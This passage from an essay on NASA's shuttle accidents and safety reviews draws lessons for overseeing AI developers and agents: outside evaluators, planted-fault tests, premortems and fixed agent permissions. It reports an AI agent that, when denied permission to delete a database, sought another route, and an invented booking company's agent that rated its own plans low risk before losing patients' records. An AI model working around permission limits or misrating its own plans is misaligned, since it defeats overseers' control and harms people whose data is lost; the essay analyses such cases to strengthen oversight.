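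A third kind of limit concerns the hazard analysis, which sets out how a fault could cause a disaster and what prevents it. NASA's rules did not require staff to reopen this analysis after an anomaly. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, add that staff could close a hazard once they had planned a remedy, even if nobody had carried it out. The foam hazard also involved two parts of the shuttle, since foam came off the tank and hit the orbiter, but from 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle.

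If NASA had reopened its analysis after every anomaly, engineers would have had to explain why foam came off STS-112 and what a piece that size could do to a wing, and reviewers could not simply have called the problem familiar. The board thought a stronger Integration Office would have insisted on this, which is plausible but impossible to test. The amount of work depends on what counts as an anomaly. Orbiters came home with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, so engineers would need one analysis for each type of damage and would reopen it when the size, place or cause was new.

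### Who has to prove what

Before both accidents, engineers who lacked data lost the argument because managers expected them to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The board wanted managers to demand proof of safety instead, and imagined one saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Under that rule, missing data counts against flying, so the refusal to take pictures of the wing would have left the managers unable to show that Columbia was unharmed. But nobody can prove a flight completely safe, so unless the organisation states how much proof is enough, a persistent doubter can stop any flight.

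The burden of proof also depends on who judges the answer. The board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost. It alone would grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. If it had existed in October 2002, Dittemore could not have turned the STS-112 foam loss into an "action" with a distant due date. The authority would have had one less reason to accept a weak analysis, but it might still have made the same mistake by failing to notice the weakness. NASA's headquarters safety office did not run the shuttle's schedule, yet it supported the next launch with its flawed 99 per cent estimate.

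A review panel can also lose its independence gradually. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a panel that NASA set up in 1981, staffed by safety organisations, to review new hazards and the reasons for closing old ones. The shuttle programme gained control of it in steps that could each have passed for better cooperation. The programme first asked to send a few advisers. After some years its representatives became members, and then they began to lead. By 2000 the programme ran the panel, its people outnumbered the safety engineers, and the panel reviewed only out-of-family problems, a category that excluded foam.

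The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected its own reforms to fade in the same way. In *A Look Ahead* (2003), it warned that the energy after an accident "will inevitably dissipate" and recommended that NASA report to Congress every year on the changes. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld suggested standards enforced from outside, which a programme short of time and money could not loosen. They supported this with a diagram of how launch pressure, complacency and safety work affect one another, which explains the idea but does not test it.

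### What NASA changed after 2003

NASA removed the bipod ramps from the tank and set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld complained in 2004 that the new centre had no system safety engineers and no procedure for reviewing every programme. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again.

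Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost a one-pound piece of foam from a different part of the tank than the 1.67-pound piece that destroyed Columbia. NASA stopped flying and removed the wind deflectors that had shed the foam. That left 37 ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that covered metal fittings on the tank. Engineers tested a new ramp shape in a wind tunnel, but it failed, and managers decided to fly the next mission, STS-121, with the old shape.

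Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reported that the largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models allowed for pieces of 0.2 pounds, which could destroy an orbiter if they broke away at the worst time and place. Engineers therefore rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning a disaster was probable over about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" meant an even chance over 100 flights, the chance over 17 would be about 11 per cent.

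At the Flight Readiness Review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief who had questioned the foam argument before STS-113, and Chris Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, voted against launching. Both wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to proceeding. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion group from three NASA centres, which called the risk unacceptable and wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

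Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, accepted the risk. He argued in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* that foam damage would not stop the crew from reaching orbit, where they could try a repair or wait on the space station for a rescue shuttle that NASA was already preparing. In a statement that NASA (2006) published, O'Connor and Scolese agreed that the ramps did not threaten the crew's safe return, but said the ramps needed a redesign before the flight. Griffin also wanted to finish the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010.

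The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called the decision unprecedented. It was a clear improvement on 2002 in one respect, because the risk stayed "unacceptable" on paper and a named person accepted it for stated reasons. NASA did not rename the hazard to make it acceptable, the step that sets a new standard in Vaughan's sequence. The objections also reached the top, whereas in 1986 nobody told Aldrich about Thiokol's.

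The reform was less effective at holding back a launch. Griffin was responsible for both schedule and safety, which the board had wanted to separate. O'Connor explained that a dissent would normally lead to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended the first, so one meeting served as both. O'Connor also saw how the flight might set a precedent. A rescue shuttle would have to fly with the same ramps, and if Discovery's damage was within what engineers already understood, "that would make it easier to justify flying the second one".

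Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely, as did every later shuttle until the programme ended in 2011. The 22 safe flights after Columbia are weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was still about two in three. There is a stronger case for the rescue plan, which would have protected the crew even if the reviewers had misjudged the foam. The plan required keeping a second shuttle nearly ready, and might have meant launching that one with the same fault.

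### Outside evaluators at AI developers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

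These arrangements are meant to counter structural secrecy. An outsider at Marshall in 1985 with the right to read the booster project's files and publish could have made the 51-B burn public, regardless of what was reported to Level I. Anthropic's terms give METR the firmer right to publish, while OpenAI's plan depends less on any one group's judgement. Both companies announced rights to access and publish, which fall short of the power over waivers that the Columbia board wanted for its proposed authority.

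Barkett and colleagues go further and recommend evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation to get access and are not funded by the developer. Evaluators whom a developer invites have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and Barkett and colleagues describe how trust between Boeing and the US aviation regulator came to replace checking. Embedded evaluation is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of whether it works. What happened to NASA's safety panel is a reason to watch whether the agreed scope narrows over the years, and whether redactions start to remove findings as well as trade secrets.

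### Testing the reviewers

Rejection rates are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers work. At the Kennedy Space Center, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted only 20 recorded rejections in 141,127 inspections over two and a half years, a rate it found implausible. Managers had told inspectors to help contractors fix faulty work instead of rejecting it, so the figures did not show what the inspectors had caught or missed.

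Planting known faults avoids this problem. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and then show the screener whether they spotted it. A company could mix flawed plans into the ones its engineers review and use software to stop a planted plan from running if someone approves it.

Suppose engineers review 500 plans in a month, ten of which are planted, and catch eight of the ten. Their catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) is very wide. The table shows how the interval narrows if the company pools several months with the same result.

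| Period | Planted | Caught | 95 per cent interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 | 8 | 44 to 97% |
| Six months | 60 | 48 | 68 to 89% |
| One year | 120 | 96 | 72 to 87% |

A single month's results are almost useless for spotting a decline. If the true catch rate had fallen to 60 per cent, engineers would still catch at least eight out of ten planted plans in about one month in six. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, the company would need about 80 planted plans before the fall and 80 after it. That would take 16 months at ten plans a month, but the invented booking company went from its first exception to losing patients' records in ten months. Planting 40 a month would shorten the wait to four months, but somebody would have to write 40 convincing faulty plans each month, and engineers would spend time reviewing plans that would never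 be used.

Planting faults might also improve attention, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common, but ten plans in 500 are probably too few to help much.

Planted faults mainly reveal inattention. To find out whether a standard has moved, a company could take plans that its engineers judged a year ago, remove the dates and original decisions, and ask the same engineers to judge them again. Some answers will change by chance, so the sample should include equal numbers of old approvals and old rejections. If the engineers now approve 20 of 50 plans they once rejected, and reject five of 50 they once approved, they have probably become more lenient. If the figures are 12 and 12, they are probably just inconsistent. Blind review takes experts' time and gives a warning only after the standard has moved. A more lenient standard may also be justified, so the company would have to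 test some of the newly approved plans.

### Changing how people judge

A review form could ask what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. This would encourage reviewers to see a near miss as an event that could have ended in disaster, the interpretation that made people more careful in experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. The question adds one sentence to each report and comes when reviewers might start to treat a lucky escape as a success. But the evidence comes from experiments on individuals, and somebody must first recognise the event as a near miss. Strong wording may also lose its effect with routine use, since even "catastrophe" was a standard category at NASA.

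Barkett and colleagues recommend a premortem before an AI system's release. Staff assume that the system has already failed and write down a plausible chain of decisions that led there. This is meant to counter the reassurance of past success by making people look for a route to failure even when nothing has gone wrong. At the booking company in September, asking "how did we lose patients' records?" might have led someone to the change that nobody noticed until the backups had gone. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2007 management article by the psychologist Gary Klein for the method, but they present no trial of it against normalization. A premortem takes little time, but it is useful only if somebody has to act on the possible failures it identifies.

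They also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing, and send them up by a route that bypasses the managers under pressure to release. In 1978 and 1979 Marshall's engineers sent two strong memos about the booster joint and apparently got no reply. Written answers would not have guaranteed a new design, but someone would have had to sign a reason for keeping the old one. The 2006 launch suggests that recording dissent can make a disagreement impossible to miss without changing the decision.

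The shuttle contractor United Space Alliance gave staff "Time Out" cards and encouraged them to halt any operation that looked unsafe. Workers at the factory that built the external tank had a card reading "This is Stupid". The board found that safety on the shop floor was good, but engineers in the same programme still kept quiet about Columbia's wing. Such cards work well when workers can see the danger, but Rocha's team needed pictures to find out whether there was any. A right to get the data would have helped them more than a right to stop work.

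### Fixed limits in place of constant approval

If people review requests poorly after the fiftieth one, a company can also ask for their approval less often. The Next Web describes how Amazon does this with its AI agents. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system grants narrower permissions for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted and which employee it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script.

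This removes the small approvals that could become precedents. A fixed rule against changing patients' records without first testing a restore would have blocked the booking company's merge, however many earlier plans had gone well. The company's agent also rated its own plans as low risk, and permissions set outside the agent would have prevented that.

Software needs to enforce the rules, because an agent may look for a way around them. Eric Brandwine of Amazon described an agent that, when asked to upgrade a database, became set on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacked permission only made it look for another route. Explaining that the action would disrupt customers worked much better, he said, but he gave no figures. The only evidence for Amazon's whole approach is reports from its own engineers. None of these measures is foolproof, according to The Next Web.

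Drift could also reappear in the rules. Employees want agents with broad access, so someone has to decide on requests for exceptions, and each exception can be used to justify the next. These decisions will be far fewer than approvals of single actions, so they are easier to review properly. Naming the person responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but they may still not know which permissions are dangerous.

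Staged release is another way to limit the damage from a bad approval. Barkett and colleagues object to schemes that move to the next stage unless someone finds a problem, because these put the burden of proof on the people urging caution. They would require positive evidence of safety at each stage and separate the power to halt a release from the power to ship it.

If the booking company's agent had merged records at one clinic first, nobody would have complained in the first week. Had the company relied on complaints, it would have moved on to the next clinic two days before the staff noticed that parents and children had the same record. Had it required evidence, somebody would have compared a sample of merged records with the clinic's own files on the first day. Checking in stages makes release slower, and a few clinics still bear the risk of the first stage, which is too small to rule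 out rare faults.

### Would this have grounded the shuttle?

The strongest objection to these remedies is that the shuttle returned from every flight with unexpected damage, so a programme that stopped for every anomaly would never have flown again. Enforcing NASA's rule against debris literally would have grounded the shuttle permanently.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that technical problems did ground the fleet for a month or more on three occasions between the return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, and the programme survived. NASA kept such stops for faults that looked clearly dangerous, so the remedies also need to catch ambiguous faults, without flagging every anomaly.

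The O-ring record gives a rough idea of how many stops that would mean. Eleven flights returned with O-ring damage after Thiokol set its limit on the depth of damage in 1984. If NASA had stopped only when damage exceeded that limit or was of a kind that Thiokol's calculation did not describe, it would have paused launches three or four times in about two years: after 51-C, 51-B and 61-A, and perhaps after 41-D, when soot first got past a ring. During the pause after 51-C, NASA would have had to study the effect of cold, a year before Challenger launched.

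NASA could have tested foam strikes before deciding whether to stop flying. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board fired foam at a wing panel and broke a hole in it. The board argued that NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to run such tests themselves. A few weeks of testing would have cost very little compared with losing an orbiter; the recovery from Challenger cost the United States $12 billion.

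The comparison makes the remedies look better than they are, because investigators already know which two problems mattered. Managers had thousands of critical parts to watch, and the same rule would have stopped launches for harmless faults in some of them. Nobody has gone through the shuttle's other anomalies to count those stops, so we don't know how much the rule would have disrupted the program.
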